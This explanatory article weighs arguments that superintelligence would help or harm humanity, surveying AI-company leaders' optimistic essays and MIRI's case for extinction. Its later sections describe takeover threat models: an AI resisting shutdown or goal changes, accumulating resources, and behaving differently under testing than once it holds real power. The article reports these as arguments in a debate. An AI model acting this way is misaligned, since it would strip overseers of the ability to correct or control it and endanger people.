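# Superintelligence and humanity: the arguments that its net effect would be good or bad

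## What superintelligence is and what its net effect would mean

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work. Nobody has built it as of December 2026, though the leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are working towards it. Heads of these companies have written essays on the cures, wealth and personal freedom they expect it to bring. Critics think it could kill or overpower humanity, or leave people well fed but with no work to do and no say in anything important. Many people on both sides agree that it would do some good and some harm, but disagree about the net effect.

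### The basic terms

The words "nearly every" matter most in that definition. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for about two decades, and no one calls them superintelligent. The usual wording goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. IEEE, the engineers' professional association, likewise says that a superintelligent system exceeds people in "virtually all" domains of interest, whereas a chess program beats them in a bounded set of tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can.

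A machine could surpass the human mind by thinking faster or by thinking differently. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge drew this distinction in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He called a mind like a person's that runs much faster "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would be a different quality of thought, which people can hardly describe in advance. Vinge doubted that speed was the important part. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed might not produce one human insight even after a thousand years of dog life. He complained that most people who speculated about superintelligence imagined only the weak kind.

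Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones. The newsletter Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) says people worry about it because, if the loop compounds, years of progress could arrive in months, faster than anyone could test or govern the results. But the loop would slow down if the difficulty of finding improvements grew faster than the systems' skill at finding them.

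Alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what people intend or value. A system can follow its instructions and still act against what people value. In Jack Williamson's 1947 novelette *With Folded Hands*, an early example in lukeprog's (2012) timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, machines follow an order to serve people, obey them and guard them from harm. They carry it out so thoroughly that they interfere in every part of human life and lobotomise anyone who resists. Alignment is also separate from capability. A very capable system may have goals that nobody would have chosen, and a well-aligned one may not be capable enough to be useful.

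### From Good to Bostrom

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the classic account of superintelligence in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow and leave human minds far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good opened the paper by writing that "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of such a machine. In a 1959 passage that lukeprog reproduces, he wrote that after the explosion nobody would need to work, and that the result might be "a Utopia" or "the extermination of the human race". He thought the important thing was to give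 the machines the aim of serving human beings.

Vinge took up the argument at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre in 1993. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge thought Good had described the runaway but shied away from its worst consequences. Such a machine, he argued, would be no more humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Two decades later, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) kept the idea of an intelligence explosion but dropped Vinge's word "singularity" because it had gathered too many utopian overtones. Bostrom argued that AI development would not end at human level, and that the train would probably "swoosh right by". He thought the stakes made the prospect worth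 serious study even if its probability was only moderately small. The publisher's summary of the paperback edition (2016) includes the book's best-known comparison, that humanity's fate would come to depend on the superintelligence just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. *The unfinished fable of the sparrows* (2014), an extract from the book, illustrates both the attraction and the danger with a story about tired sparrows who dream of an owl that could build their nests and look after their old and their young, even though owls eat sparrows.

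### Where AI stands in December 2026

When Bostrom wrote, forecasters had been placing human-level AI about twenty years away since the 1940s, and the study of superintelligence was still mostly philosophy. There is now a good deal of evidence, but it is uneven, as two results from November 2026 show.

The first is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed that had gone unproved since 1859. Many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on November 20. He said he had found it "working with Claude", the company's AI model, in a statement quoted by Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every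 step of an argument. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves is the Riemann hypothesis, and several separate checking programs had accepted the proof. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it to 76,000 lines, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #196*.

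The second result is OpenAI's estimate, in *Research acceleration* (2026), of how often its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) finish the work its AI researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46% unaided in October, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the share rose from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Some of that rise may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate, because the mix of tasks changed. Success also varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

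Recursive self-improvement has begun, though people are still involved. METR, an independent group that tests AI systems, examined Anthropic and found its models improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged that help from AI probably explained most of the speed-up. The Rundown AI cautions that METR ran no controlled experiment, that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative, and that gains on well-defined tasks may not carry over to research with vaguer goals. OpenAI researchers said in interviews that humans came up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, a recent model, but that the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for that model's successor.

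None of this amounts to superintelligence, because agents that fail at more than half of the half-day jobs their makers give them do not exceed the best humans at nearly everything. Whether they count as AGI depends on how one interprets "most intellectual work". It is clearer that they are improving than how capable they are now. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the title of their latest survey that the abilities that matter for AI research "are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure".

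People who see this progress up close can still doubt whether it is welcome. Over one weekend in September, OpenAI published an account of how AI was accelerating its research, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a warning about the dangers of that acceleration. As Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Pachocki asked AI companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules.

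### What "net effect" leaves open

Judging whether the net effect of superintelligence would be good or bad means adding up gains and losses, but the phrase "net effect" leaves out most of what is needed to do that.

The net effect depends on whose welfare counts. Many people now alive are ill or old and would gain a great deal from fast medical progress, which matters most if only the living count. If everyone who could ever live counts, extinction would mean the loss of vastly more than eight billion lives. Even among the living, the total effect can be very good while a large minority ends up worse off.

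The net effect also depends on the period being judged. A technology that puts hundreds of millions of people out of work for fifteen years and then makes their children rich looks bad over ten years and good over fifty. The benefits could also come first, with cures arriving early and the loss of control coming later.

The net effect of superintelligence depends on what would happen without it, though people often compare it with the world as it is today. Good's remark about human survival rested on this kind of comparison, since he thought things would go worse without the machine. The roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar case in 1988, in a passage that lukeprog quotes. Moravec accepted that intelligent machines threaten human existence but still wanted to press ahead, because sooner or later a deadly virus or an asteroid will come along, and a bigger, more competent culture has a better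 chance of surviving it. Vinge doubted that people had a choice. He argued that each step in automation gives such a large competitive advantage that a country which forbids it merely ensures that someone else gets there first. If he was right, the realistic alternative to building superintelligence is that somebody else builds it. Otherwise, the alternative might be getting the same cures a few decades later at lower risk, and superintelligence built in haste would have to turn out better than that.

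Suppose two sisters agree on every fact about superintelligence, and the elder is dying of a disease. Both believe that if companies build superintelligence within five years, it would almost certainly cure her disease but would carry a one-in-twenty chance of ending humanity. They also believe that thirty years of slower work would bring the same cure at far less risk. The elder sister judges the net effect of building it now to be good because she is thinking of people like herself, who would die before the later cure arrived, while the younger judges it to be bad because she is thinking of her grandchildren and their grandchildren. More evidence about AI would not settle their disagreement, because they already agree on the facts.

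Disagreements about value can be even more fundamental. In 1970 Good considered a future in which machines had replaced people entirely and were not conscious. He gave this "zombie" world a value of zero. He added that many human societies, in which most people lived in misery while a few lived in luxury, had probably been worth less than zero. On that scale, human extinction is not the worst outcome. Few people would accept this, but one can reject the scale without disputing any prediction.

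Finally, "the net effect would be good" may mean that superintelligence will probably turn out well, or that the risk is worth taking. These are different claims, because a gamble with humanity's future could turn out very well and still have been reckless. How to weigh a large benefit against a small probability of catastrophe is a separate problem.

### Human relevance and four outcomes

Much of the worry about superintelligence is that people would become superfluous. Human relevance means being needed or having a say. It is economic when a person's work is needed, political when their decisions count, and personal when other people need them. People already can have one kind of relevance without the others. A retired grandmother may do no paid work, but she votes, and her grandchildren want her in particular. A migrant worker may be indispensable to a harvest in a country where he can't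 vote. A small child has no job or vote but is central to the family's life.

People who lose their economic relevance may or may not lose their political relevance too. Vinge repeated a dark joke by the engineer Eric Drexler that governments with very powerful technology might decide they no longer needed citizens. The joke depends on the idea that rulers listen to people partly because they need them economically.

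Most of the futures that people predict, hope for or fear fall under one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | Economic relevance | Political relevance | Personal relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People die, or AI overpowers them | None | None | Only among survivors |
| People live comfortably but do not decide | Little or none | None that matters | Possible |
| People decide but nobody needs their work | None | Yes | Possible |
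| People decide and flourish | Possible | Yes | Yes, for most |

Humanity could be killed or defeated in a takeover, in which AI systems seize power against its will. People could also end up living comfortably but no longer making the decisions, and this could happen without violence. They might deliberately hand lasting authority to machines that govern better than they do, or they might lose influence gradually without ever choosing to. Williamson's humans, guarded from every harm, live in an ugly version of this world. In a pleasant version, the machines treat people kindly and medicine is superb, but elections still change nothing.

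When people decide but nobody needs their work, they keep control of their institutions and live on something other than wages. People disagree about how much this differs from flourishing, which here means that people's lives go well by standards they would endorse on reflection. Flourishing in this sense may or may not require jobs. Those who think a good life requires being useful will see a large difference between the table's two bottom rows, while those who think family, friendship, learning and play are enough may see hardly any.

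The rows describe humanity as a whole, but different people could end up in different rows. If a few hundred people controlled the machines and everyone else depended on their generosity, billions could live comfortably but have no say in decisions. One outcome could also turn into another. If a population kept its vote but lost its economic power, the vote might no longer matter a generation later.

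## The industry leaders' case that superintelligence will benefit humanity

The leaders of the top AI companies mostly describe the best of these outcomes, in which people keep making the decisions and live well. They argue that disease and poverty persist partly because too few brilliant people are working on them, and that AI will soon provide that brilliance at low cost. They disagree about how fast the benefits would arrive and who should control the AI, and most say the benefits depend on certain conditions.

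The most detailed version comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who used to do research in biology and neuroscience. His October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, tries to describe the world "if everything goes right". He had said little about AI's benefits until then, partly because AI companies that talk them up can sound like propagandists. Since the essay assumes that everything goes right, it addresses how large the benefits could be and leaves aside how likely they are.

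### A country of geniuses

Amodei dislikes the term AGI and writes instead about "powerful AI". He means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, which can do anything a person can do through a computer and can work alone on a task for weeks. It has no body, but it can direct robots and laboratory equipment. Its makers could run millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed, on separate tasks or together. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". It would count as superintelligence, but much of its advantage would come from speed and numbers, so it is fairly close to what Vinge called weak superhumanity.

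Amodei thinks the amount such a country would get done lies between two extremes. It would not transform everything within days, because someone still has to build the hardware and run the experiments. But he also rejects the view that extra intelligence would add very little because real-world data and social habits already limit the pace of progress. Economists ask how much one more worker or machine would add to output if everything else stayed the same. Amodei wants to ask the same about intelligence, and he calls the answer the "marginal returns to intelligence". Just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, a laboratory that is waiting for its mice to grow old gains little from a cleverer director.

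Amodei grants that many things would limit what superintelligent AI could do. Experiments on cells and animals take time, and many can't start until earlier ones finish. Sometimes the data don't exist. Particle physicists have many theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and superintelligent physicists might do little better until somebody built a bigger accelerator. Chaotic systems are so hard to predict that a huge increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly, and no amount of intelligence can change the laws of physics. Laws and habits can also slow progress. Amodei thinks that regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power and supersonic flight, even though both technologies work.

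These are bottlenecks, slow steps that limit a process however fast the other steps become. Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of them in time. For example, an AI that can't make mice age faster might design an experiment that doesn't use mice.

### Fifty to a hundred years of biology in five to ten

Amodei imagines AI as a virtual biologist that invents methods, designs experiments and tells lab robots or human staff which ones to run, much as a professor directs graduate students. He is answering the many biologists who have long doubted that AI would change their field much, because they picture it only analysing data, which can't produce more or better data.

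Amodei bases his estimate of the speed-up on the claim that a tiny number of discoveries, perhaps one major one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools or techniques, such as genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks that with many more talented researchers these discoveries could come at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many also came late. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes in general. Successful projects often began as side projects with few resources, so a lack of money was probably not the obstacle. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so a large number of AI biologists could pursue many of them at once.

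At ten times the usual pace, five to ten years would bring fifty to a hundred years of progress, which Amodei calls the "compressed 21st century". This estimate also assumes that nearly everything else in biology and medicine follows from the big discoveries, a premise he states but argues for only briefly. If those discoveries account for only half of progress and the other half continues at its old pace, overall progress would be about five and a half times as fast. That would still be extraordinary, but a decade would bring 55 years of progress instead of a hundred.

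He is open to the idea of a thousand years of progress in five to ten, but very sceptical about a hundred years in one, even though both would mean going at least a hundred times as fast as now. His reason is that progress involves a fixed delay, because some experiments have to run one after another, whatever else runs alongside them. If that chain of experiments takes four years, a century of progress can't happen in one year, but a great deal might happen in eight.

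Clinical trials are an obvious possible bottleneck. Amodei blames some of their slowness on bureaucracy, but more of it on drugs with small benefits. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, so researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit and weigh it against the side effects. Treatments that work very well can be approved faster, as the mRNA vaccines for COVID were in nine months. If a really good drug takes about a year from start to finish, and researchers need only a few attempts, then a decade is long enough for medicine to change radically.

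Amodei predicts a long list of results. Medicine would prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, cut both cancer cases and cancer deaths by 95% or more, prevent Alzheimer's, and double the human lifespan to about 150. He says that he used no rigorous method to compile the list and that it will almost certainly prove wrong in the details.

### Less certainty outside medicine

Amodei applies the same reasoning to the brain and guesses that AI could help cure most mental illness, including depression, schizophrenia and addiction. He also expects it to help with everyday problems, such as a short temper or poor concentration. Conditions that come from the brain's structure, which may include psychopathy, would be harder to treat.

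Amodei is less sure about poverty, because an economy depends on the decisions of governments and millions of other people. Income per head is about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. He thinks that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. Global campaigns have already eradicated smallpox, and a one-dose malaria vaccine would be much easier to distribute than repeated treatment. His "dream scenario" for growth is 20% a year in the developing world, half from economic decisions made with AI's help and half from the spread of new technology. He says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa up to China's present income per head in five to ten years. It would take about the full ten, since at 20% a year $2,000 grows to roughly $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, and China's income per head is about $13,000.

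Amodei sees "no strong reason" to think that AI will inherently advance peace and democracy, and he worries that better surveillance and propaganda would help autocrats. He proposes that a coalition of democracies secure the supply of chips, keep them from its adversaries and build a military lead, then offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that support it. He thinks that if the coalition kept its lead, AI might favour democracy everywhere, for example by getting uncensored information to people under repressive governments. This benefit therefore depends on which countries lead in AI and how they use that lead.

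Amodei turns last to work. He expects people to lose most of their economic relevance eventually, but he isn't very worried about meaning, because he thinks most of it comes from other people and that this can be enough for a good life. He will spend a day trying to get faster at biking up a mountain, and it doesn't bother him that someone else is much better at it. He finds it harder to say how people would make a living. For a while AI would leave gaps in most jobs for humans to fill, but in the long run it would become so capable and so cheap that the present economic system would stop making sense. A universal basic income might be a small part of the answer, or AI systems might run the economy and distribute resources by some scheme ultimately based on human values. He admits that nobody has yet imagined well what would replace the present system.

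### Altman on cheap intelligence

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, makes a broader argument with fewer details. In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, he wrote that two things have long limited human progress: intelligence, which supplies ideas, and energy, which is needed to carry them out. He expects both to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, after which people could in theory have anything else, given good governance. Much depends on that last condition, which he puts in brackets.

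The abundance would come from self-reinforcing loops. AI already speeds up AI research, which Altman calls a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". Revenue from AI pays for more data centres. People might have to build the first million humanoid robots in the old way, but those robots could then mine minerals, drive trucks and run the factories that make more robots and chips. Once machines build the data centres too, the cost of intelligence should fall close to the cost of electricity. When Altman wrote, an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours, the amount an oven uses in a little over a second.

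Altman expects much of ordinary life to continue in the 2030s, with people still loving their families and swimming in lakes. He accepts that whole classes of jobs will disappear, but thinks the world will be getting rich so fast that governments can consider policies they could never afford before. He says a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of today's jobs were fake, and he hopes people today would think the same about the jobs of the distant future. He also thinks humans have a lasting advantage over machines, because people care about what other people think and do, but don't care much about machines.

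He proposed that developers first solve alignment, so that AI systems reliably act on what people want over the long term. He said social media feeds don't do this, because they are very good at keeping people scrolling against their own long-term preferences. He said the aim should then be to make superintelligence cheap and to keep any one person, company or country from having too much of it.

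By 2026 this second step had become central to his case. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that either a few companies will control superintelligence or power will be spread among people. He promised that OpenAI would resist the first outcome, and said that AI labs should not make the key decisions about AI alone. In June, in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) compared AI to electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s, where the first benefit was light at night but the larger ones came from what people later did with it. They think concentrated power makes societies fragile. One of OpenAI's three main goals is now to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI.

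Altman and Pachocki reject the idea of automating everything, which they say would be unfulfilling and dangerous. They say machines should serve people's goals, and that a lasting job for people will be "deciding what is worth doing". This is in tension with another of their three goals, an automated AI researcher, with AI systems doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. They answer that alignment is too hard for people to solve quickly without AI's help, and that the automated researcher must stay under human direction. They don't explain why people should keep deciding if machines come to judge better, a point people in the field were openly disputing by November.

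### Who should hold it, and how general it should be

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had distinguished personal from central AI more sharply. In his July 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that others in the industry, whom he didn't name, want to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work, and that humanity would then live "on a dole of its output". He would give each person an assistant that knows them deeply, probably through glasses that pick up what the wearer sees and hears, and let them use it for whatever they value. OpenAI's aim of a personal AGI for everyone now sounds much like his. Amodei comes closer to the view Zuckerberg attacks. He can imagine people living on what an AI economy gives them, though he treats this as one possibility with plenty of problems.

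They disagree more deeply about whether wide access is safe. Altman sees it as the main protection against tyranny. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei pointed out that the people who could release a plague today usually have long training, steady habits and a career to lose, so they rarely want to. He warned that a "genius in everyone's pocket" could give the same ability to a malicious person without that discipline. Altman accepts that AI could make it easier to create a new pathogen. He wants society to prepare defences that work against any pathogen, and can imagine periods when OpenAI would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". Amodei doubts that defence would keep up, because a disease spreads by itself while vaccination and treatment take a huge organised effort. He would rather stop the models from helping anyone make a pathogen.

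Mustafa Suleyman, who founded a superintelligence team at Microsoft, questions whether the systems should be so general. Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, proposes AI that works on particular problems, such as diagnosis or clean energy, with limits on how much it can do by itself. He says nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how people would control a system designed to keep getting smarter than they are. He told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that simply accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission". He thinks the narrower approach can deliver almost all the benefits without the most extreme risks. His main example is Microsoft's diagnostic system, which by his figures solved 85% of a set of very hard published cases, while doctors reached about 20% at best.

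But a collection of expert systems, each limited to its own field, is closer to a chess program than to superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. If Suleyman is right, humanity can have most of the benefits without building what Altman and Amodei describe. The strongest reason to doubt him is Amodei's virtual biologist, which would need broad abilities to invent new methods and run a whole research programme.

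Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, bases his case mostly on science. He has long described the company's plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. DeepMind's AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, earned him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Amodei cites AlphaFold as a proof of principle, though he adds that it is a narrow tool in a narrow domain.

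The least worried of these optimists is the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he called AI quite possibly the best thing civilisation has ever created (quoted in Shin, 2023). He expects it to augment human abilities and help solve long-standing problems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Actually, AI will save the world, not destroy it* (2023), and he flatly denies that it will destroy the world. He also wants the free market to decide AI's future, according to the summary accompanying *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (Andreessen and Casado, 2023). By contrast, Amodei wants legislation and export controls on chips, and Altman and Pachocki want an international organisation that could slow development when necessary.

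### What the claims rest on

Amodei bases some of his predictions on past trends. He notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades, which he thinks puts humanity on course to eliminate most cancer this century even without AI. At that rate, deaths would fall by about 64% in fifty years and 87% in a hundred, so the 95% reduction he describes would require a faster decline. His case for a lifespan of 150 relies even more on past gains. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, but Amodei concedes that this came mostly from preventing early deaths, often in childhood, and that slowing ageing would take different methods. He adds that drugs have extended the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%.

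Altman's favourite trend is the improvement of AI itself. He wrote in an earlier post, which Lockwood quotes in *The Intelligence Age*, that deep learning "got predictably better with scale". This is a reason to expect more capable machines, but the leaders need an argument about mechanisms to show that such machines will produce cures. Amodei's account of biology is the best of these arguments, because he says what would have to be true for it to work and where it might fail. Altman also offers a mechanism, robots that build robots, but he says little about what could slow them down.

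The third source of support is the history of technology, especially farming. Meta's letter says that 90% of people were farmers 200 years ago, and that machines freed their descendants to do other things. Altman tells much the same story. Amodei draws a different conclusion from this history. He argues that farm workers could move to factories because machinery replaced only some human abilities, whereas AI is coming to match the general range of human mental abilities and so would also be good at the new jobs. If he is right, the history of farming supports the claim that society will get richer but not the claim that people will find other work.

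Altman also promises to resist the concentration of power, Zuckerberg to share the benefits widely, and Suleyman to build only AI that stays subordinate to people. Such promises, even if sincere, are weak evidence about the future. Suleyman observes that less safe systems may develop faster, which puts pressure on everyone to compromise on safety. The executives also have money at stake. Even the pro-growth newsletter fasterplease calls Altman "hardly a disinterested observer" in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*.

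Some of the claims are predictions about what machines can do, while others will come true only if people make choices they haven't yet made.

| Claim | Main support | Prediction or choice |
|---|---|---|
| Biology advances 50 to 100 years in 5 to 10 (Amodei) | Mechanism | Mostly a prediction about experiments and trials |
| Intelligence costs little more than electricity (Altman) | Mechanism | Mostly a prediction about automated construction |
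| Half of the health gains reach the poorest countries (Amodei) | Past health campaigns | Depends on donors and governments |
| AI strengthens democracy (Amodei) | Mechanism, which he doubts | Depends on who leads and how they use the lead |
| Ordinary people hold the power (Altman, Meta) | Promises | Depends on companies and laws |
| People live well without being needed (Amodei) | Comparison with hobbies and friendship | Depends partly on how society shares income |

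The claims about medicine are the least dependent on politics, and they are also the ones that the leaders argue for most carefully.

### The change of tone by 2026

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes Amodei's January essay as an attempt to jar people and a sequel to his 2024 essay. Amodei again imagines a country of geniuses, but now asks what a national security adviser should fear if 50 million of them appeared somewhere in about 2027. They might have hostile goals of their own and take over, or they might obey anyone, including terrorists. A dictator or a company might use them to seize power. Even if they were peaceful, they could put huge numbers of people out of work and concentrate wealth in very few hands. Finally, he worries about the side effects of rapid change, such as people becoming addicted to AI, or following its instructions all day and living a "good" life without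 freedom.

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei has warned about AI's risks for years, but he still thinks the odds are good if people act carefully. He rejects the claim that AI will inevitably seek power, which he says rests on mistaking a vague conceptual argument for proof. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found Amodei's essay entirely consistent with his earlier statements. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings.

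Amodei became more pessimistic about jobs. In 2024 he stressed that people would stay useful for some time through comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. In 2026 he wrote that if AI is thousands of times more productive than people, even the small costs of dealing with them could make trade not worthwhile. He repeated his 2025 prediction that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He fears that the displaced workers will share lower intellectual ability rather than a particular occupation, so retraining would help them much less. His growth figures also rose. In 2026 he recalled suggesting in 2024 that sustained growth of 10 to 20% a year might be possible, but the 2024 essay described 20% as the dream scenario for poor countries.

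Amodei also came to put more emphasis on recursive self-improvement. In a 2024 footnote, he expected it to happen but thought that slow experiments and other constraints would limit its effect. In 2026 he wrote that AI might be only a year or two away from building its successors by itself, and feared that whoever was ahead would keep widening their lead. The two views can both be true, because slow-growing cells would delay medical advances but not cyberattacks or propaganda. This is a problem for the optimistic case, since it suggests that some of the dangers would arrive before the cures.

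Altman's tone changed less. In 2025 he hoped that humanity would pass "uneventfully through superintelligence". In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thezvi argued that this was far too comforting, because things would not be fine by default. In April 2026 Altman wrote that a good outcome "is not guaranteed", and that OpenAI might need to work with governments and rival labs to solve serious safety problems before going further. Pachocki's public call in September for a slowdown went further than anything the two had written together. Yet Fortune (2026) reported that in July Altman was already thinking about what comes after superintelligence, and that he said this was the first time in more than a decade he had thought about "the next thing".

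All of these leaders except Andreessen say what would make the outcome bad. Altman warns that a small misalignment does great harm when hundreds of millions of people use the system, and he fears that a few companies will control superintelligence. Zuckerberg worries about AI that replaces large parts of society, and Suleyman about a self-improving system that nobody can contain. Amodei worries about all of these, and about autocrats who no longer need human soldiers or police willing to carry out their orders.

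In that essay, Amodei did not think that stopping development would avoid the dangers. If one company stopped, others would build powerful AI nearly as fast, and if all the democracies stopped, the autocracies would continue. The most he could propose was to deny chips to autocracies for a few years and use the time to build more carefully. But he wrote that even simple measures like this had mostly failed to win over American policymakers, because there was so much money to be made.

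## The case that superintelligence would kill or overpower humanity

Amodei continues to develop AI because, he argues, somebody else would build powerful AI anyway. In their September 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that it makes no difference who builds it. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on alignment for two decades, and Soares is its president. They expect machines to have "weird, strange, alien preferences" rather than a hatred of people, and think that the pursuit of those preferences would leave no humans alive.

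The two also set out their case, with four colleagues, in MIRI's *The Problem*. It comes down to four premises:

1. Training shapes how an AI system behaves, but it does not specify the system's goals.
2. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to interfere.
3. A system much more capable than people would win a conflict with them.
4. If the first attempt goes wrong, there may be no second try.

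If all four claims are true, the first superintelligence will probably have goals that nobody chose, take what it needs to reach them, and succeed. MIRI's leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments intervene soon and forcefully.

### Goals that nobody chose

Engineers write the procedure by which a modern AI system learns, not the rules by which it makes decisions. The procedure adjusts billions of numbers inside the system until its outputs score well. In an interview that MIRI quotes, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of this kind of AI, compares the engineers' role to designing the principle of evolution. A high score shows that the system behaves well in training, but several different goals could produce the same behaviour.

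MIRI uses junk food to illustrate how a system can end up pursuing something other than what it was trained for. Evolution selected human ancestors for leaving descendants, but people developed a taste for sugar and fat. That taste served them well until junk food was invented. Similarly, a system trained to satisfy customers might learn to pursue signs of satisfaction instead, and nobody would notice until it found a way to produce those signs without satisfying customers.

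MIRI thinks developers can't yet reliably give an AI system any particular goal, whether well or badly chosen. *Why ASI alignment is hard*, an outline on the forum LessWrong, adds that they can't check afterwards exactly what they have built.

In *The Problem*, MIRI calls it a fallacy to treat good and bad outcomes as equally likely just because nobody knows what goals a superintelligence would have. A lottery ticket doesn't have a 50% chance of winning just because it must either win or lose. People need breathable air, land for crops and a narrow range of temperatures, and MIRI thinks most states of the world a machine might aim for would lack these conditions.

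### Why people would be in the way

In this argument, a system can have a goal without having feelings. Stockfish, the top chess program, feels no pride, but it keeps playing to win whatever its opponent does, and when one plan fails it finds another. MIRI expects the same persistence from any system that can finish long and difficult projects, because things repeatedly go wrong in such projects.

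Suppose such a system's goal is to move a ball up a hill. A person who blocks the path is then an obstacle, just as a wall would be. So is a person who wants to switch the system off or change its goal, since either would leave the ball at the bottom. The system would have reason to resist them even without an instinct for self-preservation. It would also have reason to collect money, computers and influence, even without a desire for power, because these help with almost any project. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) credits this point to a 2008 paper by Stephen Omohundro. Humans use land and energy that could serve other ends, so they might die out much as animals do when a farmer clears a forest.

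The publisher's description of the book compares the resulting conflict to a chess match against a modern program. A beginner can be sure she will lose without knowing which move will beat her. By this argument, being unable to say exactly how a superintelligence would win is no reason for comfort. MIRI adds that computers tend not to stay at the human level for long. In Go, they went within a year from never having won a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one to the strongest.

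Amodei rejects much of the argument, but he doesn't think people would be safe just because an AI system in a data centre has no body. He points out that it could take control of existing robots, and that it could get people to act for it, since they already do a great deal of work for others they have never met. He thinks his "country of geniuses" would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. He and MIRI disagree about how likely it is to make that choice.

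The last premise is that developers may not be able to make superintelligence safe the way engineers usually make a technology safe, by letting it fail and then fixing it. MIRI fears that some faults in AI systems will show up only once the systems are strong enough for those faults to be fatal, so developers would have to get many things right on "the first critical try". Testing beforehand may not help much, because a system that knows it is being tested may behave differently once it has real power. Similarly, an employer can't find out whether a candidate would abuse great power by giving him power in a board game while he knows that she is watching.

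### Why the promised benefits would not count

Yudkowsky and Soares could accept everything Amodei says about what AI could do for medicine. A superintelligence might well be able to cure cancer, but it would do so only if its goals included helping people. In their view, if alignment fails, everyone will die, so the benefits can come only after somebody has solved alignment, and building a superintelligence before then brings them no closer.

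Waiting would therefore only delay the cures. MIRI thinks there are, in principle, ways to build AI without these faults, but it treats this as a long-term hope. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI ethics if someone builds it will we all die* describes the remedy as a worldwide delay of superintelligence until its makers can guarantee alignment.

If superintelligence would kill everyone, including whoever builds it, companies and countries gain nothing by winning the race to build it. But a government that doesn't accept this argument still has a strong incentive to race, which is why MIRI wants a halt that covers everyone.

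All this depends on failure being almost certain. If alignment had an even chance of success, people would have to weigh the benefits against the danger.

### Does the argument assume a single goal?

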